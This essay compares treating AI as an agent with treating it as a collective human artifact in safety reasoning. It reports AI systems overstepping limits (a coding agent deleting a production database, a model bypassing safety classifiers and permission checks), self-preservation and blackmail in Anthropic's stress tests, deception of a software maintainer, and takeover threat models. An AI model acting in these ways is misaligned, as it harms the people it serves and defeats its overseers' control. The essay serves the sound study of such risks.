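# Treating AI as an agent or as a collective human artifact, and what each view does to safety reasoning

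## The two descriptions of AI and what they are used to decide

People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence describe AI systems in two ways. Those who take the *agent view* think it is best to analyze a system's safety by treating it as an actor that represents its surroundings and acts to change them to suit its goals. Those who take the *artifact view* think it is better to treat the system as the product of many people's recorded work, judgment and labor, much as one might treat a library or a bureaucracy. The systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the products that companies build with them. The description people start from affects which dangers they look for and what they do after an accident.

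In an invented case, a bookkeeping firm connects an AI system to its cloud storage and tells it to cut the monthly bill by a third. Overnight the system finds a very large folder that nobody has opened in fourteen months, and deletes it. The bill falls, but the folder held the only copies of a client's records.

In the agent description, the system's goal was to lower the storage bill, and it believed that this folder was large and unused. It could have compressed the files, moved them to slower, cheaper storage, or asked someone. It chose deletion, which was quick, and its goal took no account of the client's loss.

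The artifact description of the same night includes far more people. System administrators wrote manuals and forum posts that treat old folders as clutter, and the model learned from them. Data workers, whom developers pay to write and rate training material, rated answers that finished a job higher than answers that stopped to ask. The developer shipped the product without a confirmation step before deletion. The firm gave the system permission to delete and kept no backup.

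The two accounts are consistent, but they lead an investigator to ask different questions. An investigator who thinks of the system as an agent will ask what it was pursuing and whether it would do similar harm with a bigger goal or wider access, while one who thinks of it as an artifact will ask who supplied each part and which of them could have prevented the loss.

Something close to this happened on April 24, 2026, to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent called Cursor, running on the model Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem while working in a test version of the company's software. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to send the cloud provider, Railway, a command that erased the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Railway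 later restored the data. A similar accident had happened the year before, when an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes (Fortune, 2025).

Both descriptions appeared in accounts of the PocketOS incident. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in its incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". The company's founder, Jer Crane, blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote a confession that included the line "I guessed instead of verifying." The confession is weak evidence for either description, because a model that has learned from human apologies will tend to generate one when a customer demands an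 explanation, whatever caused the deletion.

### How developers build a language model

The description of AI as a collective human artifact depends on who contributes what at each stage of production. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, lists these stages in order, from collecting data to monitoring a product after release.

Before any training, developers and data workers gather, clean and filter the material. The people who wrote, drew or recorded it, mostly for some other purpose, are the model's *contributors*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. The company drew on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as well as its own crawler, data from outside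 partners, and the interactions of people who use ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. Earlier OpenAI models generated further material. Those models also learned from people, so contributors shaped this material indirectly.

The next stage is *pretraining*, in which the model receives the beginning of a document and predicts what follows. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the strengths of the connections between its parts. Over weeks or months, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI developer Anthropic, explain why this task is harder than it sounds. A model needs the method of multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend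 her for a job that he secretly wants himself, it needs some representation of what David wants. They call the characters that a language model can simulate *personas*.

A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has no fixed role until *post-training* shapes it into an assistant. Developers train it further on selected examples (supervised fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that rewarded kinds of output become more likely. The reward can depend on human preferences or, as is common for mathematics and code, on whether the answer passes a check. In the second case, human judgment enters earlier, when people choose the problems and decide what counts as success.

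The people at this stage are easier to identify than the contributors, though developers rarely name them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions workers, engaged through data-work platforms, who select preferred answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic's staff also train the models toward a written "constitution" of values. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work. According to Marks and colleagues, all this refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users meet. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs we can sensibly discuss even though he isn't real.

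So far the model only produces text. To let it act, developers add *scaffolding*, software that gives it memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and that helps it plan over many steps. Then whoever deploys the system decides what it may access or change. In the storage case an employee of the bookkeeping firm made that decision, and studying the model's weights would not reveal that employee's role. After release, developers collect feedback from users and update the product, so users' judgments also shape the system.

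### What makes something an agent

Whether a thing put together in this way is an agent depends on what the word means. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), define an agent by three features:

1. It has representational states, which depict how things are in its environment.
2. It has motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be.
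3. It can process both kinds of state so as to intervene when the environment fails to match the specification.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the idea with tea. A person believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to the kitchen; the belief and the desire together explain the walk. The definition is undemanding. It does not mention consciousness or free will, and the example with which List and Pettit themselves begin is a simple robot. (Their conditions for holding an agent *responsible* are stricter.)

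*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) applies the definition to a language model. The model's representations are its weights, which store information from pretraining, and its activations, the temporary values inside the network that encode the current context as it processes a text. Its motivation comes from the user's prompt and any fine-tuning, and its capacity to intervene is its ability to generate text.

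That last item fits least well, and Dai points out that a model which writes "action A is better than action B" has not done A or B. Tools close much of this gap, so the storage system fits List and Pettit's definition better than a chatbot without tools does. It has a list of folders in its context and an instruction to reduce the bill, and text it generates runs as a delete command. If the bill is still too high afterward, the system can look for something else to delete.

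In *Representation and Agency*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that goals and representations are not enough for agency without some unity of purpose. People weigh their goals against one another in a fairly stable way. A system that serves one goal at the expense of another, then does the reverse a moment later, defeats itself however clever each step is. Suppose the storage system deleted the folder on Monday, then on Tuesday used more resources trying to recover it than the deletion had saved. An observer would then have less reason to explain its behavior by its goals. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, so on this account a system can be more or less of an agent.

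The other reservation is that the definition leaves out the most important features of an agent. Dai contrasts it with the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that agents are beings to whom things matter and whose purposes are originally their own. Taylor wrote that a payroll computer calculates the payroll only because people use it for that. By this standard the storage system is not an agent, because it is the firm that wants a smaller bill.

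That may be right about what agency is, but it offers limited reassurance, because a system can do damage while pursuing a purpose that people gave it. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched subordinate agents with permission checks disabled. The company judged that these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task and served no independent goal. The storage case is similar.

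### Two true descriptions of one system

A system can meet List and Pettit's definition of agency and still consist entirely of other people's work. A firm, for example, is made of people and their labor, but economists still explain its conduct by ascribing goals to it, because the explanation works. By contrast, ascribing a goal to the pedestrians on a street as a group explains nothing. List concludes that organized collectives can be agents in their own right, over and above their members. If so, something of human origin can also be an agent.

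Defenders of the artifact view draw a different conclusion from nearly the same comparison. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) observe that people easily treat markets and states as agents, and that they talk about chatbots the same way. They argue that large models should not be viewed "primarily" as intelligent agents, which still allows for describing them as agents in a secondary sense. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi went further in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calling it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. That claim seems defensible if agency requires motives of one's own, as Taylor holds, but too strong under List and Pettit's less demanding definition, at least for a model with tools and a task.

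So both descriptions can be true of one system, as they are of the storage system. People disagree about which description should guide safety work, and accepting that a system is an agent does not settle that question. Dai, for example, grants that a capable language model may well count as an agent in List and Pettit's sense, but still concludes that, for ethical purposes, people should study AI as the outcome of political processes in which the conflicting aims of many people have to be reconciled.

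### What to compare

If the dispute is about guidance, each view should be judged by what it leads people to do. Dai separates forward-looking questions about what to build from backward-looking ones about who is accountable for a harm. A finer division into threat models, accountability mechanisms and interventions suits safety work better.

A *threat model* describes what could go wrong, how it could happen, and who or what would cause it. An analyst with the agent view takes the deleted folder as a sign that the system treats whatever its goal omits as expendable. This worry grows with the system's abilities, and its most extreme form is *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An analyst with the artifact view sees the folder's deletion as the result of a rating scheme that favors finished jobs, built into a product that thousands of firms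 have bought, many of which have no backups. That threat can grow even if the model becomes no more capable.

An *accountability mechanism* is a rule or practice that makes someone explain, repair or pay for harm. Under the artifact view, many parties could be held accountable, perhaps too many, including the firm, the developer and the managers who wrote the raters' instructions. Under the agent view, the accountable party is the AI system, which has no money and, as Dai notes, no obvious way to bear a penalty. Defenders of the agent view therefore have to make a person or company accountable too, for instance by requiring the developer to test how the system pursues its goals.

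An *intervention* is a change made to reduce the chance or size of a harm. The two camps would agree on many interventions. Both would tell the bookkeeping firm to withdraw the system's permission to delete and to keep a backup where the system can't reach it. They are more likely to disagree about when enough has been done. An investigator who sees only the artifact might stop once the firm has corrected its settings. That might not be enough, because at PocketOS the agent got its power to delete from a key it found in an unrelated file, and Crane had configured it with explicit safety rules. An investigator who sees only the agent might have the model retrained to ask before deleting but leave the rating scheme unchanged, in which case the next model would learn the same habit.

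## The case for treating AI as an agent

Defenders of the agent view can accept that an AI system consists of other people's work, but they hold that its danger depends on what it does, whatever went into it. The bookkeeping firm's storage system may have learned its habits from administrators' manuals and raters' preferences, but a system that had learned the same habits from simulated puzzles would have deleted the same folder.

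Proponents of the agent view also think that goals make AI a different kind of hazard from older technology. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, contrasts AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid the cleanup. An AI system with a goal might resist efforts to contain it if they would keep it from reaching that goal. Engineers can usually assume that a hazard will not respond to their precautions, but they can't assume this about a capable enough agent.

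### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosophical basis for this way of talking is Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which he explained with the example of a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but either would take far too long. So she assumes that it is trying to win and knows where the pieces are, works out what a good player would do, and is often correct. Dennett held that anything whose behavior this method reliably predicts has beliefs and desires, and that having them requires nothing more.

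It makes sense to treat language models the same way, because nobody can work out what a model will do by reading its billions of weights. Suppose the bookkeeping firm blocks deletion but still tells the storage system to cut the bill. We can predict from the goal alone that the system will try something else, perhaps canceling a service that somebody needs. We could not predict this from a complete list of the people whose writing was used to train it.

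Carlsmith sets a similar standard. He counts a system as a planner if people can predict its behavior by assuming that it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. The objectives need not be simple, constant, or written down anywhere inside the system. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, qualifies, but thermostats and forest fires don't. A program that merely writes out a business plan on request doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't choose its words to advance an objective.

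The hard part of predicting an AI's behavior from its goal is identifying the right goal. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a trial in which Anthropic told its model Claude to run an office vending machine at a profit. Claude found suppliers for the specialty drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked for them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Predictions based on the goal of making a profit would have been wrong about much of this, and predictions based on the goal of pleasing whoever was asking would have been more accurate. So an instruction is only a first guess at a system's goal. Some behavior is hard to predict from any goal, such as Claude's proposal to deliver products in person wearing a blue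 blazer.

### Why almost any goal might lead to power

*Instrumental convergence* is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out a version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Carlsmith's summary, the shared intermediate goals are to stay in existence, keep one's present goals, become more intelligent, develop technology, and acquire resources, each of which helps an agent achieve nearly any other goal.

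A more capable version of the storage system would still aim only to lower the bill, but it would have a good model of the firm, including the people who run it. From that model it could work out that wider access would let it remove more files, and that an administrator who switched it off would end the savings. Nothing in its goal would count against getting the access or resisting the administrator. If it picked whatever lowered the bill most, it would do both, even though nobody had designed it to seek power and it had no ill will toward anyone.

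Carlsmith limits the claim to systems that plan, understand what power would do for them, and have some objective their designers did not intend. He treats it as an empirical claim that could turn out false. The evidence he had in 2021 was modest. In one experiment, OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. Both teams learned to take control of the movable blocks and ramps, because the team that controlled them tended to win. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how much planning those programs did.

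Critics have asked why intelligent machines would seek power when many people don't seem especially hungry for it. Carlsmith answers that it depends on how easy power is to get. Most people won't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Conscience, laws, and rivals of roughly equal ability also restrain people, and an AI system might have none of these restraints.

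I'd be a mistake to think that this disposes of every objection.

 

Training might remove the tendency to seek power, since developers penalize any power-seeking they can see, and a system might learn never to consider such plans. Carlsmith imagines an electrical grid controller that wrongly sends all the electricity to one of two towns during storms but never tries to take over extra computers to do it. For that to hold in general, a system would have to overlook every time that more power would help, even though its own model represents this. He doubts that this is easy to arrange but does not rule it out, and he names instrumental convergence as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

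### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith makes the hypothesis part of a longer argument about systems that plan, understand what gaining power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. He gives each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people will be able to build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
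| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
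| That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%. He raised his estimate to above 10% in May 2022. He treats the numbers as rough, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%.

The premise about the difficulty of building safe systems matters most. The premise that humanity loses power permanently has the same 40% probability, so making either one certain would raise the product to about 13%. But the later premises depend on alignment being difficult. If safe systems were about as easy to build as unsafe ones, there would be little reason to expect trillion-dollar failures, let alone a permanent loss of power. The difficulty premise is also the one that depends on instrumental convergence.

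Carlsmith offers two reasons to believe it. The first is that developers have to train a system on some measurable stand-in for what they want, and a system optimized hard for the stand-in can score well without doing what they want. One program, rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The second reason is that even a perfect measure selects for behavior and does not determine the goal behind it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but many humans care more about other things.

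He still gives the premise less than a 50% chance of being true. Strong training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, ordinary testing should expose many faults, and a system would need a fairly specific pattern of incentives to successfully pretend to be safe.

Some of the other uncertainty has shrunk. In 2021, Carlsmith thought that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. In 2026, Gardhouse and colleagues wrote that agents had entered the mainstream and that companies used them widely to produce software and conduct business. A reader who now treats feasibility and incentives as certain, and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers, gets an overall probability of about 10%.

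### Agency as a matter of degree

Less dramatic harms also depend on agency. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a line between agents and everything else. They name four features that increase a system's agency, especially in combination. They sort the harms by type and do not assign one to each feature, but the features do make different harms more likely:

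- *Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it. It may settle on a method that nobody foresaw, as the storage system did.
- *Directness of impact* is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between. A mistake can then take effect before anyone catches it, as at PocketOS.
- *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which it acts as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective. People whose interests the measure leaves out, like the bookkeeping firm's client, may bear the cost.
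- *Long-term planning* is the degree to which its decisions build on one another toward a goal, or its predictions reach far ahead. Here the harm can build up slowly. A recommendation system that optimizes a long-run measure has an incentive to change what its users want, if that improves the measure.

A person who compiles a literature review with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest, so the person no longer decides which papers matter. A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator and still have little agency in this sense, because it affects only the product in front of it.

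Chan and colleagues worry most about harms that are spread out or delayed. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They also expect communities to lose some of their ability to govern themselves as they hand decisions to AI systems, and power to concentrate among the few who run those systems.

Chan and colleagues say that none of this moves moral responsibility from people to machines. Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides human labor and choices. Chan and colleagues share those concerns but conclude that people who think an AI system cannot have agency will not notice when they are giving up their own.

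### The blackmail tests and the chimpanzees

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would turn against the organizations they worked for. The best-known scenario was first used with Claude Opus 4. *Agentic Misalignment*, by the programmer Willison, quotes the description in Anthropic's safety report. The model had access to emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it with a new system and that he was having an affair, and it often tried to blackmail him.

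Anthropic then extended the tests to 16 leading models from several developers. *Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the design. Each model worked for a fictional company and had a harmless business goal, invented but sensitive information, and the ability to send emails. In some versions, the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), models under enough pressure chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or to keep running. All 16 showed some form of this behavior, which Anthropic named *agentic misalignment*.

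The scenarios were highly artificial, since the researchers had closed off the ethical options. This artificiality is a large part of the complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

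Attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language also began with striking anecdotes. A chimpanzee named Washoe, who had learned 132 signs, saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace then systematically reviewed videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim. Funding for the field collapsed after he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

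Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the scheming studies, which they say rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, and use vague theory and inflated language. In one well-known study, models instructed to give wrong answers did so more often than models instructed to give right ones, which may show only that models follow instructions. Other researchers told a model to finish its task and also to shut down, then reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a more mundane version of this test, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and also that another is better, to see whether it wavers. They trace part of the trouble to the intentional stance itself, because people readily attribute beliefs and desires to anything that acts a little like a person. They add that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly has not shown any desire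 to hurt people.

Defenders of the agent view can answer part of this criticism well, because a stress test can show that a behavior is possible without estimating how common it is. Some of the more mundane explanations for the behavior are also not reassuring. A model that wavers between conflicting instructions matters little when they concern desserts, but a great deal when one of them is to shut down. A model that is only playing a role can still do harm if it has access to a working email account. Summerfield and colleagues themselves think scheming is possible in principle, because badly specified rewards produce unwanted behavior, training text contains many examples of human scheming, and models already set themselves intermediate goals without being told to.

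The reply does not justify claims about how often models misbehave in ordinary use, or about what they "really" want. Those claims require controls and a count of all the cases in which the model did not misbehave. Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 is closer to what the critics ask for than any blackmail scenario.

### Interventions that follow from the agent view

If danger comes from what a system pursues, the natural first step is to test its behavior when its goal conflicts with its instructions or with other people's interests. Such tests can sample only some of the inputs that matter for either kind of alignment Carlsmith defines. A *fully* aligned system would avoid misbehavior on every physically possible input, while a *practically* aligned one avoids it on the inputs it will actually receive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen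 et al., 2025) describes how a system can learn a goal that produces the intended behavior throughout training and testing but different behavior once people start using it.

Developers can also try to train better goals into the system. They might reward the storage system for asking before it deletes anything it cannot restore. This approach has the same difficulty as the boat race. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in November 2026 that getting answers people like is not the same as getting a system to pursue the goals they intended. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), an article for Forbes Australia, reports that Hinton and Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human ratings, regard it as a temporary fix.

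Limits on autonomy do not depend on getting the goal right. Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting a system's knowledge to one field, narrowing the actions it can take, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. The bookkeeping firm could have the system propose deletions and leave the decision to an employee. But every such limit leaves the customer with some of the work they were paying to avoid, so competition discourages such limits.

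Bengio and colleagues would go further and build powerful AI that is not an agent. Their proposed *Scientist AI* has one part that generates theories that could explain the available data, and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would explain what people say and do instead of imitating them, and state how uncertain it was. They propose using it to help scientists, to support safer research into more advanced AI, and as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit people had set. For the storage system, it would estimate the chance that the folder held the only copies.

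A skeptic might doubt that a system this capable could stay free of goals. Carlsmith allows that a system which only answers questions can be an agent if it plans its answers to bring about some outcome. A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, as when an election forecast influences voters. Bengio and colleagues propose two main safeguards against this. They would fix the training objective so that it does not depend on the system's effects in the world, and ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence. They also expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution that a larger system would approach more closely. This argument is theoretical and describes an ideal system, so experiments would have to test how well it applies to systems that only approximate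 the ideal.

Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to pursue the proposal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. By July 2026 LawZero had produced a formal safety case for a non-agentic system that would monitor other models and block their actions, as Digital Journal reported in *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). The guardrail design assumes that companies will keep building agents, in partial agreement with Carlsmith's premise about incentives.

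### Where matters stand in late 2026

The evidence no longer comes only from fictional companies. In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio writes that in recent months agents had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, including cyberattacks. That month, AFP (2026) reported that workers had resigned from major AI companies, warning of threats to human life.

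Christiano described another case at the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto, that November. As Field reports it, the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues wrote their critique, was evaluating a Claude agent when it posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent then deceived the person who maintained the software, with the help of a second agent posing as a user. This is a single anecdote, the kind of evidence Summerfield and colleagues warn against relying on. But it answers one of their criticisms, because deceiving a maintainer on a public site is more than playing a role in a fictional office.

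Christiano warned in the lectures of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge on Earth and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. This is close to what Carlsmith means by humanity losing power. If development continues as fast as possible, Christiano thinks the chance over three years is "something like a coin flip", and he sees a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. He puts the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

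These are one expert's judgments, and an estimate like a coin flip doesn't come from an experiment. They deserve attention partly because Christiano helped create the standard method of training models on human preferences and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He said that the past three to six months had looked roughly as he would expect shortly before something very bad happened. He said of the AI labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

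## The case for treating AI as a cultural and social technology

Christiano's warning makes sense only if AI systems are actors or soon will be. In *Science* in March 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued that debates of this kind start from the wrong comparison. They classed large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which people use to benefit from what strangers have learned.

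### The people behind a cover letter

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a job application and within seconds gets a good cover letter, apparently written by a single clever machine. Farrell and colleagues say she is really dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the data workers who rated the model's output. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs*, gives a parallel from programming. Someone who asks a model for a line of code to clean up a data file is dealing indirectly with the people who used to answer such questions on the forum Stack Overflow.

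A library also connects readers with strangers, but the reader gets each book as its author wrote it. A large model can turn a plain argument into flowery metaphor or condense ornate prose, which is why Farrell and colleagues also compare it with markets and bureaucracies. They borrow the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that a price condenses scattered knowledge into one usable number. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can buy less of it without knowing about the bad harvest that caused the increase. Government statistics similarly condense information about a population, and a large model condenses a body of text.

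The critic William Cullerne Bown accepts that models are cultural technologies but not that they are social ones. He objects that a market yields a single number and an election picks a winner, while a model can do many different things. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell replies that bureaucracies create classifications that people also use for many tasks. That seems right about bureaucracies, but it leaves the comparison with markets weaker.

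Farrell and colleagues also explain why the applicant thinks she is talking to someone. Large social systems are hard to think about, and people have long used invented characters, such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, to pass on what they know. A chatbot is another such character. This may well be true, and it would explain why people see an agent in a chatbot even if there were none. But people attribute beliefs and desires to one another out of much the same habit and are usually right, so the explanation doesn't show that they are wrong about chatbots.

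Their more direct argument is about what agents can do. People and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. In a post excerpted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell traces this argument to earlier work by Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, who hold that language models lack direct contact with the world their training text describes. A child can find out whether a toy floats by putting it in the bath, while a model can only draw on what people have written about toys and water.

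### Coarse-graining and limited minds

If a model condenses human writing, what it leaves out matters. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi approach this through Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, political science and early AI. Simon's idea of *bounded rationality* is that people can't process enough information to find the best option in a complicated world, so they settle for one that is good enough. They also build institutions that divide the work of gathering knowledge and making decisions among many people.

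Simon saw computer programs and offices as closely related. In January 1956 he and his colleague Allen Newell had written a program for proving theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. So, as Shalizi recounts, they gave index cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, who proved the theorems together by each acting as one component of the program.

Large institutions rely on what Farrell and Shalizi call *coarse-graining*, which means summarizing something complex by keeping some features and discarding the rest. Macaques do this when they signal submission to one another. The signals add up to a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so each monkey can decide whether to fight without remembering every past encounter. Gossip serves a similar purpose among people who know each other, while millions of strangers need prices, census categories and official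 statistics. All these summaries are *lossy*, meaning nobody can rebuild the original from them.

A language model is a coarse-graining of the text it learned from, and it is unusually hard to inspect. Anyone can read a census form and see which categories it lacks. But a neural network forms its own internal summaries, some of which may match no human concept, so people may be unable to say what it has discarded.

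The bookkeeping firm's storage system also used a summary, which consisted of the folder's size and how long it had gone unopened. For most folders, those two facts would be a fair guide to whether the firm could spare them, but they didn't include what this folder held. Someone thinking about coarse-graining would ask who chose those two facts, and who gains or loses when everybody relies on them.

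### How grain grades moved money in Chicago

Farrell and Shalizi answer questions like these with an example from the historian William Cronon. Nineteenth-century Chicago merchants wanted to sell grain to buyers across the country who could not inspect it, so they sorted it into a few broad grades. This made trade much easier, because a buyer who knew the grade knew roughly what he was getting.

Some invented numbers show what happened next. Suppose wheat can score from 0 to 100 for quality, and a bushel sells for $1.00 in the top grade, which starts at 80, and for 80 cents in the grade below. One farmer sells the owner of a grain elevator a bushel that scores 90 for $1.00, and another sells him one that scores 70 for 80 cents. The owner mixes them. The mixture scores 80, so he can sell both bushels as top-grade wheat for $2.00, after paying $1.80 for them.

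The extra 20 cents comes from the first farmer's ten points above the cutoff, for which he received nothing. The grade discarded the difference between 80 and 90, but that difference was still in the grain, and the elevator owner could use it because he handled grain from many farms. He didn't have to lie, because every bushel he sold met the published standard.

The farmers felt that the elevator owners were stealing from them, but they had trouble organizing against a scheme that looked technical and was hard to explain. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar trouble with AI. People may know that a model-run process is treating them badly but be unable to name the distinction it fails to make, especially if there is no ordinary word for it. The comparison is limited because a farmer who doubted the grades could look at his own wheat, while few people can examine a model.

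### Threats that do not depend on a machine's goals

Developers train models to perform well on average, so a model gives up accuracy in unusual situations to gain it in common ones, and it may give no sign that its answer is unreliable. Farrell and Shalizi cite a comparison between human officials and the algorithms that now make some of their decisions. An official can use an odd case to rethink what the policy is for, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it already has, sometimes with great confidence. Farrell and Shalizi also cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner on public consultations. A model can sort thousands of comments into common themes, but it is weak at finding the one comment about a problem that nobody in the ministry had thought of. Finding such problems is a large part of the reason for consulting the public.

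AI can still do some new things, since it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But in mathematics, a system can use a proof checker to test whether its argument works. No comparable test exists for a benefits claim from a family whose circumstances fit none of the categories.

The same tendency could make culture more uniform. If most applicants use the same few models, their letters will drift toward whatever was most common in the training data. Farrell and colleagues compare this with the sociologist Max Weber's fear that bureaucracy and markets would deaden modern life. They also cite John Stuart Mill's opposite view that trade would acquaint people with other ways of living. They think models could have the effect Mill described if developers built several with different perspectives and had them debate.

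Farrell and colleagues expect policymakers to concentrate on what AI makes measurable and neglect the rest, much as central banks before 2008 watched a few key figures while trouble built up in the housing market. People also adjust their behavior to what officials measure. Senior Chinese officials have judged provincial administrators partly by economic growth, and the administrators have responded by manipulating the growth figures. If senior officials use reports written by a language model, Farrell and Shalizi predict that their juniors will write documents to influence the model. The worst precedent they mention is Maoist China, where inflated harvest statistics led the central authorities to take the crops, and more than 30 million people starved.

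Writers and publishers have long needed each other, but each side profits when the other gets less. Large models worsen this conflict because a few companies own them and can process nearly all the available writing at once. Farrell and colleagues think power will move toward those who can make full use of AI and away from the people who supply its data or have it used on them.

A safety team that thought only about goals could miss all of this, because none of it requires a model to have goals. But the comparison with older technologies offers no guidance on Carlsmith's worry that an AI system might itself find ways around the precautions. In Chicago, the elevator owners found ways around the grain-grading rules, while the grades themselves stayed as they were.

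### Editors, libel law and financial regulators

People developed ways to limit the harms of earlier technologies. Farrell and colleagues list editors, peer review and libel law as checks on print, and election law, deposit insurance and the US Securities and Exchange Commission as checks on democracies, bureaucracies and markets. These checks worked unevenly and needed constant revision. They came about because people inside and outside each industry pushed for them over a long period.

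Farrell and colleagues list analogies but don't draft the corresponding rules for AI. Some are easy to imagine. A newspaper editor checks a writer's work before the public sees it, and an agency that used a model to decide benefits claims could have an official review the unusual ones. Libel law makes publishers pay for damaging falsehoods, and legislators could make companies pay for those their chatbots generate. The SEC makes companies disclose their finances, and a similar body could make developers disclose what their models do badly.

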